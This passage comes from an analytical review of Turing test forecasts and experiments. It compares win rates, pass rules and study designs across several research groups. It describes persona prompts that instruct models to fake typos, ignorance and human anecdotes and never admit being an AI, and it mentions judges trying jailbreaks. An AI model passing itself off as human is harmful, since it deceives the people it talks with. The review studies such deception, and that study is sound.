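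Traders also disagreed about what the GPT-4.5 result meant. One bought shares after the paper came out, acknowledging that the games lasted only five minutes but calling the result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test very soon. Another had tried the experiment's website and thought the judges weren't very good. This trader argued that judges who can't tell the human from the machine should pick at random, so they should never choose the machine more than half the time. A third took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, people with science PhDs as witnesses, and hours for each interview.

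The argument about judges is partly right. A 73% win rate shows that the judges weren't guessing and had a wrong idea of how people sound in a chat. Better-informed judges might correct this idea, or even treat excessive "humanness" as a sign of a machine. But judges consistently choosing the machine over real people as the human is a stranger and stronger result than judges being unable to tell them apart, and it isn't evidence that the test was easy.

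At least one trader was much more confident than the rest. In early 2026, this trader said they had predicted November 2026 two years earlier, and gave a 90% chance of a date from August to December 2026. As of December, there was no public report of a test that met Barnett's criteria.

### Using a Turing test to settle AGI markets

The same disagreements came up when a user deleted the account that had created a long series of markets on when AGI would arrive. The markets' description loosely defined AGI as a system that can learn and reason across a wide variety of problems as a human does, and their creator was no longer there to clarify it. Daniel Reeves, a Manifold moderator who disclosed that he had bet heavily against AGI in the next few years, asked traders whether the markets should copy the high-quality Turing test market instead.

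Most people who replied to Reeves on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* disliked the idea. One argued that the first AGIs would come from big companies trying to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test of deception would resolve a year or two late. Another expected the test to produce many errors in both directions. This trader wrote that as AI improves, expert judges learn more about its odd weaknesses and ask more trick questions, which many people would also fail.

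Reeves thought nearly everyone agreed that an AGI would have to be able to pass a long, informed, adversarial test, even if passing wasn't enough. Some of the replies contradicted this by suggesting that AGI could arrive a year or two before a machine passed. Several traders preferred a definition based on work, such as an AI that could replace a remote employee.

The price of the high-quality Turing test market reflects two kinds of bets, which affects how to interpret it. Some people were in effect betting on AGI, which the market's title and the countdown clock encourage. Others were betting on whether anyone would run a particular test.

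Real-money markets are of little use for forecasting when a machine would pass the Turing test. Forecasting AI Futures tried to find every market on when AGI would arrive, and the two real-money prices it reported, in 2025, were on whether OpenAI would announce AGI that year. Traders gave this a 27% chance on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. Forecasting AI Futures noted that OpenAI might make such an announcement for publicity, so even a correct price would overstate the chance of AGI. The prices also don't measure whether a judge could tell the machine from a person.

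### The Turing test for speech

One market on a Turing test has been settled. At the end of 2024 Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, published ten predictions for 2025 in *Forbes*. The sixth was that an AI system would pass a "Turing test for speech" by talking so well that people couldn't tell it from a human. Toews didn't specify how long the conversation would last, how many judges there would be or what percentage of them the machine had to fool.

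A Manifold user turned the prediction into a market, *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*. Because the prediction lacked some details, the user had the market resolve according to Toews's own grading of the predictions. The price was 76% when the market had 15 traders. The market closed with 18 traders and resolved as no on 15 December 2025.

Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Wrong" in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. Voice products had spread quickly, but ChatGPT still replied with a noticeable delay, sometimes handled interruptions badly and often sounded too polished. Its lack of real emotion became more obvious in longer conversations.

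Toews based this judgment on the experience of talking to ChatGPT while knowing it was ChatGPT. This isn't a Turing test because it has no hidden participant and no human witness for comparison. People who know they are talking to a machine notice faults that they might forgive or miss in a stranger on the phone. Toews may have been right that a voice model would have failed in 2025, but the market settled on one person's opinion, so its traders were in effect forecasting that opinion.

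In the same set of predictions, Toews called the written Turing test "a solved problem", meaning that the average person could no longer tell whether they were chatting with an AI in an ordinary conversation. At about the same time, Manifold's high-quality market had an expected year of 2032. Both could have been right, because the traders were considering tests in which experts had hours to question the AI.

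## Controlled experiments in which machines passed

The best evidence that a machine can pass for a person comes from experiments run since 2023. These experiments had between a few dozen and more than a million judges, far more than most of the public contests. The judges were mostly students, paid volunteers and people who found a game online, so they were closer to Turing's "average interrogator" than a panel of computer scientists would be. The most careful researchers also preregistered their work, publishing their predictions before collecting any data.

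### Two-party tests

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an online game called "Human or Not?". A player chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a bot. In *Human or Not?*, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) reported that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so most chats had only four or five messages from each side.

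The company gave its bots persona prompts. One bot played Maria, a sassy 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who misspelled words, was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions. Others had the day's local news and weather in their prompts, and some left the chat if a player was offensive.

Players guessed right in 68% of games overall, 60% against bots and 73% against people. Jannai and colleagues set no threshold for passing, but they compared the 68% with Turing's forecast that judges would have no more than a 70% chance of being right, and thought the forecast had partly come true. The overall figure depends on the share of games that involved bots, and the three percentages imply that this was less than half. An even split would have given 66.5%, still under 70%, though players had two minutes rather than the five Turing specified. Players judged bots to be human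 much less often than they judged people to be human, in 40% of games compared with 73%.

Many human players also posed as bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases they typed. This seems to have had little effect, since about 75% of their partners still recognised them as human.

In 2023, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California San Diego, ran a public Turing test online. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt the researchers tried. Judges took real people for human in 66% of games, ELIZA in 22%, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in 20%.

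For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, instead of relying on visitors to a public website. They randomly assigned some participants to act as human witnesses, and each of the others judged one five-minute conversation with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Both GPT models used an adapted version of the best prompt from 2023, which told them to write like a young person who kept things short, used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

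Jones and Bergen rejected 30% as an arbitrary pass mark and used 50%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4 would pass if the rate at which judges called it human was not significantly below 50%, meaning that chance could easily explain any shortfall. Judges also had to call ELIZA human significantly less than 50% of the time, to show that they could detect a bad imitation. The results met both conditions.

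But the better benchmark in a two-party test is how often judges call real people human. These judges did so significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. If half their conversations had been with people and half with GPT-4, they would have been right about 56% of the time. The paper's title overstates the result, although that rate is not much better than guessing.

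Other researchers have adopted the 50% mark anyway. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of voice systems, players listen to recorded dialogues and judge whether the second speaker is human. The researchers cite Jones and Bergen in treating a system judged human more than 50% of the time as one that people can't distinguish from a person.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, passed by either measure. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with students in a longer version of the GPT-4 study, published under the same title. Judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. The researchers still said the study showed a pass only "on some interpretations".

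A second group of students read transcripts of these games without taking part. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, found that these readers took GPT-4o with the slangy prompt for a human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people. When GPT-4o was told only that it was in a Turing test and should persuade the judge that it was human, the figure was 30%.

The readers were right 60% of the time overall and the judges who had asked the questions 64% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) had found a gap of about 16 percentage points, but its readers and judges came from different groups of people. If the smaller gap is right, ordinary judges gain surprisingly little from choosing their own questions, although Turing's argument depends on their freedom to do so.

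### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen then moved to the three-party test and released their results as a preprint in March 2025. *PNAS* published the final version, which added an experiment, in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge saw two chats on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and wrote the first message in each. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge decided which was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages.

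The two main machines were GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and each played with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also included the rules, recent news, and facts that participants would share, such as the psychology courses on offer that term. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. They delayed each reply according to its length, so that speed wouldn't give the machine away.

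GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA served as baselines. These are the win rates:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

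The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. GPT-4o had persuaded 77% of judges in the two-party test with a persona, but won only 21% of games here without one. The change of format probably accounts for some of that drop. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take" to do so.

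Jones and Bergen argue that the result counts even if the machine passed only because people told it how. They say that every machine needs instructions of some kind, that people wrote ELIZA's rules too, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Their argument seems right, and Turing also let programmers use tricks.

The objection applies more strongly to the size of GPT-4.5's victory. The human witnesses received no advice on which sort of person judges find convincing, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played the introverted 19-year-old. The 73% therefore compares a coached machine with uncoached people. Ordinary people are still the right comparison for a test of whether a machine can pass for an ordinary person.

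Every machine fooled the students less often than it fooled the Prolific participants. The students asked more questions about logic and maths, but that can't be the main reason, because they were also more accurate with all but one type of question. Jones and Bergen think it helped that judge and witness attended the same university. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 74 of 107 games.

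### A pass rule that rests on finding no difference

A machine again passed if its result was not significantly below 50%, which can also happen because the trial is too small or the participants aren't paying attention.

The results show how lenient this standard can be. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of 76 games (42%) on Prolific. With so few games, that isn't significantly below 50%, so it would have passed on that evidence alone. It failed clearly with the students, and Jones and Bergen don't count it as passing. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of 108 games with the students, which they do count as a pass. If it had won 45, its win rate would have been significantly below 50% by an ordinary test. A machine with a true win rate of 40% would have about a one-in-three chance of passing in 108 games.

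The experiment included ELIZA to address this problem. ELIZA won significantly less than half of its games in both groups (18% and 27%), so the judges weren't picking at random and the experiment was large enough to detect a weak machine. But those rates are easy to distinguish from 50%, so ELIZA's failure doesn't show that the experiment would have detected a machine that wins 40% or 45% of the time, as LLaMa may have been when it faced the students.

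The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test is much stronger than the evidence that LLaMa did. Jones and Bergen had also preregistered a stronger hypothesis, that the persona machines would win significantly more than half of their games. GPT-4.5 did so with both the students and the Prolific participants, while LLaMa did so only on Prolific. GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games in all, and judges who were guessing would produce a result that extreme less than once in a billion experiments.

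A strict reader might object that a machine judged to be the human in 73% of its games isn't indistinguishable from a person, since the judges consistently told the two apart but mislabeled them. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem. If both witnesses were people, judges might well pick the same one as the human most of the time, and nobody would conclude that the one they picked was a machine.

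### Fifteen minutes

Because five minutes may be too short, Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment with 205 Prolific participants, in which every game lasted fifteen minutes and judges couldn't stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages, so a judge typically saw 44 across the two chats. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

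GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa won 56% of 151 and ELIZA won 17% of 95. Both language models passed and ELIZA failed, which fits the earlier pattern. GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%, and LLaMa's was not significantly above 50%.

Longer games may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's drop could be due to chance, since each figure comes from about 150 games. But in the five-minute experiments, judges had also done better against LLaMa in games that ran longer. Within the fifteen-minute experiment, though, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. The gap between GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific and GPT-5's 59% is weaker evidence that time mattered, because the models were different and Jones and Bergen had chosen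 the prompt before GPT-5 was available.

Any improvement judges gained from tripling the test's length was not enough to make them better than guessing. The two lengths are too close together to predict the result of a two-hour test. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours, which they expect could be more demanding.

### What the judges asked

In the five-minute three-party games, judges made small talk in 61% of conversations, asking about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50%, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined when he wrote about sums and chess. In 19%, the judge asked whether the witness was human.

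Small talk is a natural way to judge a stranger, but it works poorly for detecting a language model. The most accurate judges in Jones and Bergen's games typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore everything it had read before. Few judges tried either tactic. Strange messages might work because models see little like them in training, or the judges who thought of them might have been better judges.

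Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at exposing a machine, though Kapor had bet that such questions would do so. Jones and Bergen think they fail because the training data contain a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. "Human or Not?" reports a similar result. In 650,000 conversations about personal relationships, players spotted bots about 60% of the time, the same rate as in other conversations.

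In the 2024 two-party test, however, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, close to the 78% for those who asked about logic and maths. Models may have become better at answering questions about human experiences since GPT-4, or the 2024 figure may include easy games against ELIZA.

In "Human or Not?", rudeness was a better sign of humanity than any personal story. Partners recognised 87% of rude or vulgar players as human, against 69% of very polite ones. Vulgarity could also help the bots, since players spotted vulgar bots only 52% of the time. Players who commented on spelling did slightly worse than average against bots, probably because AI21 Labs had told the bots to make typos and players took typos as proof of a person. Players who made requests that a chatbot normally refuses did slightly better than average, spotting the bot in 65% of those games.

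Turing had predicted that a machine would need to make deliberate mistakes, and the judges' reasons suggest that he was right. Judges in the three-party games most often cited the witness's writing style (27% of reasons) or how the conversation flowed (23%). A witness's lack of knowledge was among the most accurate reasons. One judge chose a witness as the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

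Ignorance is a useful clue that a witness is human, because people can't help showing it, while a language model with no persona tends to answer whatever it can. The 2024 prompt told the model not to seem too knowledgeable, especially about maths and languages. Other parts of a persona help indirectly, because nobody is surprised when a bored 19-year-old doesn't know the capital of Ethiopia or doesn't bother to answer. But judges who relied on this clue were still right more often than most, so the machines evidently didn't feign ignorance often enough to make it unreliable.

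ELIZA accidentally benefited from the same expectation. Some judges chose it as the human because it was sarcastic or unhelpful, unlike a modern chatbot. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's 23% therefore seems to reflect less gullibility than sensible reasoning by judges who wrongly assumed the machine would be a recent one.

Much of GPT-4.5's margin over real people probably came from style. The persona prompt raised its win rate from 36% to 73% without adding anything to what the model knew. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain GPT-4.5's success, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the actual person, not just plausible, in at least half of the games. But if judges treat slang and careless typing as signs of humanity, a machine can beat a real person by using more of both than the person does. The model still had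 to hold a coherent conversation, since adding typos to ELIZA's replies wouldn't have been enough to win.

In both the 2024 study and the three-party study, judges who said they knew a lot about language models were no better at spotting them than other judges. In the 2023 public test, however, knowledge of the models and practice at the game were both associated with higher accuracy. None of these studies recruited experts, and reading about chatbots is different from studying how they fail. Jones and Bergen propose testing specialists in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback. Those changes would bring the experiment closer to the adversarial tests that many forecasting questions describe.

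### A video test by the company that built the machine

In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus claimed a pass in a much harder medium, live video. It announced in *Griffin* that 48% of people who had a one-minute video call with its new model thought they had talked with a real person. Its earlier systems had fooled about 2%. Tavus called this the first pass of a real-time "video Turing test" and said participants did not know what they were talking to.

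张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, writes that the percentage comes from a Tavus test in which 26 of 54 people took the model for human. According to the report, a machine passes if a considerable share of people mistake it for a person within a short time, a rule too vague to establish what would count as failing.

The result shows impressive progress. Toews complained in 2025 that ChatGPT's voice handled interruptions badly, whereas Griffin can listen while it speaks, nod along and interrupt, although it still reacts more slowly than a person. The earlier systems also serve partly as a control, as ELIZA did for Jones and Bergen. People accepted only 2% of one set of avatars as human, so they were not simply accepting everything they saw.

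Still, 48% is hard to interpret because the newspaper gives no figure for how often participants would have accepted a real person. Judges in the two-party text tests called real people human about 70% of the time, but the share might be 95% on a video call. If so, participants shown equal numbers of humans and Griffins would have been right nearly three-quarters of the time.

The sample of 54 people is also so small that even 21 mistaken verdicts, or 39%, would not have been significantly below 50%. A minute is only a fifth of the time Turing allowed. Other researchers can't easily repeat the test, because Tavus has given the model only to a small group of testers, saying that people could too easily mistake it for a human.

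## Experiments in which judges caught the machine

Other researchers ran three-party tests at about the same time as Jones and Bergen, and their machines did much worse. In January 2025, two months before the 73% result came out, Sharon Temtsin, Diane Proudfoot and two colleagues reported that all but one of their judges had identified GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the machine. Proudfoot is the philosopher who calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000. Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions closely because they thought earlier experimenters had strayed from them. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and the machine simultaneously, with no time limit. The researchers also staged Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, as a benchmark for the machine.

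*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) gives the detection rate in that experiment as 97%. If each judge gave one verdict, a single mistake at that rate means there were 29 to 39 judges. A machine that fooled judges 30% of the time, as Turing forecast, would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of fooling at most one judge out of 29. So GPT-4 Turbo, as Temtsin and colleagues set it up, fell well short of even the 1950 forecast. It could have matched the man–woman benchmark only if judges had also caught the men almost every time.

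### Ten games on WhatsApp

Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, reported a similar failure on a much smaller scale. In ten tests over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, judges correctly identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. They caught it because they thought its intellectual abilities surpassed those of an individual person, not because they found something it couldn't do.

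Turing foresaw that judges could catch a machine for being too clever, and instructions can largely fix this problem. In UC San Diego's account of the three-party study, Jones calls it "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". A model that judges catch this way has probably been given little instruction in hiding its abilities.

Judges who were guessing would get nine or more out of ten right only about 1% of the time, so Restrepo Echavarria's judges could clearly tell the machine from a human. With only ten games, though, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. A machine good enough to win 30% of its games, as Turing forecast, would still lose at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time.

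Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarria's claims that nobody had yet run a minimally serious Turing test and that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Giunti distinguishes absolute pass criteria from relative ones. An absolute criterion sets a fixed number, such as judges being right only 50% of the time in a three-party test, while a relative criterion measures how close the machine comes to a real person's score. In the 2024 two-party test, GPT-4 met the absolute 50% mark but scored 13 points below the real people.

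Giunti accepts both the two-party and the three-party format, but they produce different data. In a three-party game, judging one participant human means judging the other a machine, so each game yields only one independent verdict. In a two-party test, the verdicts on people and on machines are separate, and a researcher has to collect both. In both formats, the criterion concerns the machine's true probability of fooling a judge, which can only be estimated from the games. A trial of ten games can fairly be criticized as too small for a precise estimate, but it is just large enough to rule out that ChatGPT-4 meets the 50% criterion.

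Restrepo Echavarria's result also conflicts less with Jones and Bergen's than it seems to. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4o with only a minimal prompt lost 79% of its games overall and 83% of its games against student judges. Judges who are right 83% of the time will get at least nine right in almost half of all ten-game trials, so nine out of ten is about what one would expect with a GPT-4 model that has no persona.

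Temtsin's judges did better than that. If their true accuracy had been 79%, a group of 29 would have made at most one mistake only about 1% of the time. Something else in that experiment probably helped them, and the lack of a time limit is an obvious candidate. But the judges and instructions were also different, and GPT-4 Turbo was an older model than GPT-4o.

### One small model under two sets of rules

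Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, computer scientists at Ariel University in Israel, wanted to show that the design of a test can determine its result. They ran the same model through a simple test and a stricter one, each with and without a persona prompt. In the simple version, which resembled "Human or Not?", a judge chatted in one window for two minutes and then said whether the other party was human or machine. The other party was always a machine, and judges earned 50 cents whatever they answered.

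In the stricter version, the judge chatted with a machine and a human witness in two windows for five minutes. The researchers gave each participant instructions for one role only and used a short quiz to screen out people who hadn't paid attention. Judge and witness each earned another 50 cents if the judge answered correctly, so both had a reason to expose the machine. All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

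The persona prompt told the model to make occasional typos, hesitate, change its mind, share personal anecdotes and never admit to being an AI. These are the shares of judges who gave the right answer:

| | One chat, two minutes | Two chats, five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No persona prompt | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Persona prompt | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

The stricter test raised judges' accuracy by about 25 percentage points with or without the persona. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a model can pass one version of the Turing test and fail a more robust one. They are right about this model, but the study can't show which changes mattered, because they changed the number of chats, the time, the pay, the quiz and the roles at once.

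The simple test also had no human participants to identify, so a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored 100%. The 68% and 44% figures therefore reflect the judges' suspicion as much as their skill. The figures for the stricter test don't have this problem.

The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the two main models in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion. Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might give different results. Still, the model did notably well for its size. With the persona prompt, it won 9 of its 31 games (29%) in the stricter test. One more win would have put it at 32%, above the 30% mark that the University of Reading used to declare Eugene Goostman a success.

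Rahimov and colleagues also compared judges' accuracy by conversation topic. The weather was the most common topic, and judges who discussed it were right 73% of the time, close to the average. Judges were right 83% of the time on five rarer topics, including humour, logic and personal experience, but that percentage represents five correct answers in only six conversations, so it's hardly evidence that those topics make judges more accurate.

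### Objections to the passes

Rahimov and colleagues make several criticisms of Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment, including that the chats had too few messages, with a median of 8 compared with 14 in their own experiment. Jones and Bergen's later fifteen-minute games largely address this criticism, because the median chat had 22 messages and GPT-5 still won 59% of its games.

Another complaint is that the judges had little reason to try hard, with no bonus for a correct answer and no quiz on the instructions. The fifteen-minute experiment doesn't address this, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest paying judges for accuracy. One comparison supports Rahimov and colleagues. Judges in their stricter test mistook the bare Llama model for the human only 7% of the time, while Jones and Bergen's judges chose ELIZA 23% of the time. But some of the judges who chose ELIZA were expecting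 a modern chatbot.

Rahimov and colleagues also suspect that switching between judge and witness over eight rounds confused the participants, and that judges who had caught one machine looked for the same faults in the next, which might be a different model. They point out that the judges got worse over the rounds, though practice might be expected to improve them. Fatigue could also explain the decline. If it is large, the machines' win rates against fresh judges would be somewhat lower than the published rates. Each judge in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study had only one conversation, but that was a two-party test, so its results can't show whether repeated rounds made judges worse here.

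Rahimov and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that a machine should never do better than 50%, so a higher score means the researchers ran the experiment badly. They make this argument about the 2024 study, but that was a two-party test, which has no such ceiling. Even in a well-run three-party test, judges with a mistaken idea of how people type can favour the machine.

They also object that personas, typos and deliberate delays, like those in "Human or Not?", make the test measure deception instead of the machine's own ability. This is true, but Turing designed the test as a game of deception. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" and treats the models' skill at it as a warning. Rahimov and colleagues used a persona prompt themselves, which strengthens their case for the stricter test.

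### Seventy-two thousand quick verdicts

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. The three language tasks were writing image captions, associating words and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were estimating the dominant colour of a scene, naming three objects in it and producing a sequence of eye movements over it. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, this gave 36,499 responses. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then tried to tell which responses came from machines.

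Human judges labelled the machines' captions as AI only 46% of the time and their conversations 47% of the time. They therefore took the conversations for human 53% of the time, about the same as the 54% for GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study.

Most of these tests aren't Turing tests, because the judge rated a single response or a finished conversation and couldn't ask questions. The researchers therefore call them "Turing-like". The human judges averaged nearly 40 tests each, so they can't have spent long on any one.

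The study included a live test in which judges questioned a person and a machine. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo from the person every time, but did not always do so with Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct when its safeguards were disabled. GPT-3.5 with a persona prompt had persuaded half the judges that it was human in Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, so the same family of models has scored from zero to 50% depending on the test and the instructions.

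Manifold traders argued that companies train their models not to pass for people. Consistent with that argument, LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards removed did better in the live test than GPT-3.5-Turbo. But LLaMA-3-70B is also the newer model, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues found the clearest remaining gap between machines and people when they used AI judges, which were better than human judges at telling the two apart. Machine and human answers therefore still differed in regular ways that most people didn't notice. Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, simple programs that learn to draw a boundary between two groups of examples. For the language tasks, the examples were embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text.

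The comparison was unequal because the researchers had trained the AI judges on labelled examples, and most of the human judges had no training. In a follow-up, they gave human judges feedback and retrained a classifier on as many examples as those judges had seen. The people then did better at colour estimation, but the classifier still did better at object detection and at predicting eye movements.

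A chatbot acting as a judge seems to be far worse than a trained classifier. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots tried to tell people from machines and identified three AI participants across 98 tests. If most of the tests included a machine, that is much worse than guessing and would suggest that the chatbots called nearly everyone human. The Kurzweil–Kapor wager bars its judges from using this kind of help.

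Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model imitated people and its scores on conventional AI benchmarks. Forecasts that date the Turing test by extending a trend in benchmark scores may therefore be unreliable. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at seeming human, and Restrepo Echavarria's judges caught ChatGPT-4 because it seemed too capable.

### Which difference explains the conflict

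The experiments in which judges caught the machine differ from Jones and Bergen's passes in at least five ways: the model, the prompt, the length of the conversation, the format, and how skilled or motivated the judges were. Most of the studies differ in several of these ways at once. Only a few comparisons come close to changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, and they all use three-party games:

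| What changed | Machine | Win rate before | Win rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal prompt to persona prompt | GPT-4.5 (Jones and Bergen) | 36% | 73% |
| Minimal prompt to persona prompt | LLaMa-3.1-405B (Jones and Bergen) | 38% | 56% |
| No persona to persona prompt | Llama 3.2 1B (Rahimov and colleagues) | 7% | 29% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, both with minimal prompt | – (Jones and Bergen) | 21% | 36% |
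| Five minutes to fifteen | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona (Jones and Bergen) | 65% | 56% |
| Paid volunteers to students as judges | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona (Jones and Bergen) | 65% | 45% |
| Paid volunteers to students as judges | GPT-4.5 with persona (Jones and Bergen) | 76% | 69% |

The evidence is strongest for the persona prompt. It raised the win rate by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points for three very different models, in experiments by two separate groups. Rahimov and colleagues saw the same effect in their simple test, where the share of judges fooled rose from 32% to 56%. Judges are likely to catch a model that gets little advice on how to seem human, and this probably explains most of the gap between Restrepo Echavarria's result and Jones and Bergen's.

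The model also matters, but less than one might expect. With the same minimal prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but it still lost most of its games. LLaMa-3.1-405B, released in 2024, did about as well as GPT-4.5 with that prompt, and the gap between them appeared when they were given a persona. Temtsin, Restrepo Echavarria and Rahimov each tested a model from 2023 or 2024, and nobody has publicly reported repeating their designs with a recent one. Their detection rates of 90% or more describe those models and shouldn't be carried over to today's.

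Changing the judges made a surprisingly large difference to LLaMa's results, about as large as the persona did. But the students also shared a university with their witnesses, so the difference may be due to the change of witnesses as much as the change of judges.

No experiment isolates the effect of a bonus, a quiz or a second chat window. Rahimov and colleagues could measure these effects separately by adding their changes one at a time, which would need perhaps four or five more groups of judges. With groups of about 30, though, they would detect only very large effects.

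### An hour or more, and expert judges

As of December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a Turing test of a language model in which every game lasted at least an hour, or one for which the researchers had recruited experts in how such models fail. Temtsin's judges could talk for as long as they liked, but they did not have to talk for an hour. So nobody has yet run the kind of test that Kurzweil and Kapor, or Barnett, described.

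Claims about tests longer than Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games rest mainly on argument rather than experiment. Rahimov and colleagues expect models to struggle to stay consistent over long conversations, and Kurzweil has said that keeping a consistent personality is the machines' remaining weakness. Both claims are plausible, since a model that invents a hometown in the third minute has to give the same one in the ninetieth, and a judge with two hours has time to check.

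But more time doesn't automatically help. Taking the majority of several verdicts makes a judge who is usually right more accurate, but it makes one who is usually wrong less accurate. Judges were right in only 41% of their fifteen-minute games with GPT-5, and at that rate a majority of nine verdicts would be right only about 29% of the time. If judges keep making small talk and treating slang as a sign of humanity, two hours will make them more confident in the wrong answer. The extra time helps only if they use it differently, or if the machine makes mistakes late in a conversation that it doesn't make early on.

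This is why expertise might matter more than length. The studies so far measured expertise only by asking ordinary judges to rate their own, and in Jones and Bergen's recent studies self-reported knowledge made no difference. In Rahimov's simple test with the persona prompt, judges who rated their experience with AI as advanced did worse than those who rated it intermediate, which the researchers attributed to possible overconfidence.

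Two findings suggest that real experts would do better. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers could learn to separate human from machine answers, so the answers differed in detectable ways, although a person may not be able to notice the differences. In Jones and Bergen's games, the few judges who tried nonsense messages or jailbreaks were the most accurate, and an expert would presumably try these in every game. Developers could train a model to resist those tactics once they were well known, so the advantage might not last.

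A cheaper experiment would give ordinary judges a page of advice on which questions work and compare them with judges who had none. An hour-long test wouldn't be expensive either. About 200 games would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a machine with a true win rate of 40% from a perfect imitator. Each game needs one judge and one witness, so the test would take 400 hours of people's time, or $6,000 at $15 an hour. Paying the judges $100 an hour for their expertise would raise the total to $23,000, slightly more than the stake in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager.

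## How each forecast fares under each pass rule

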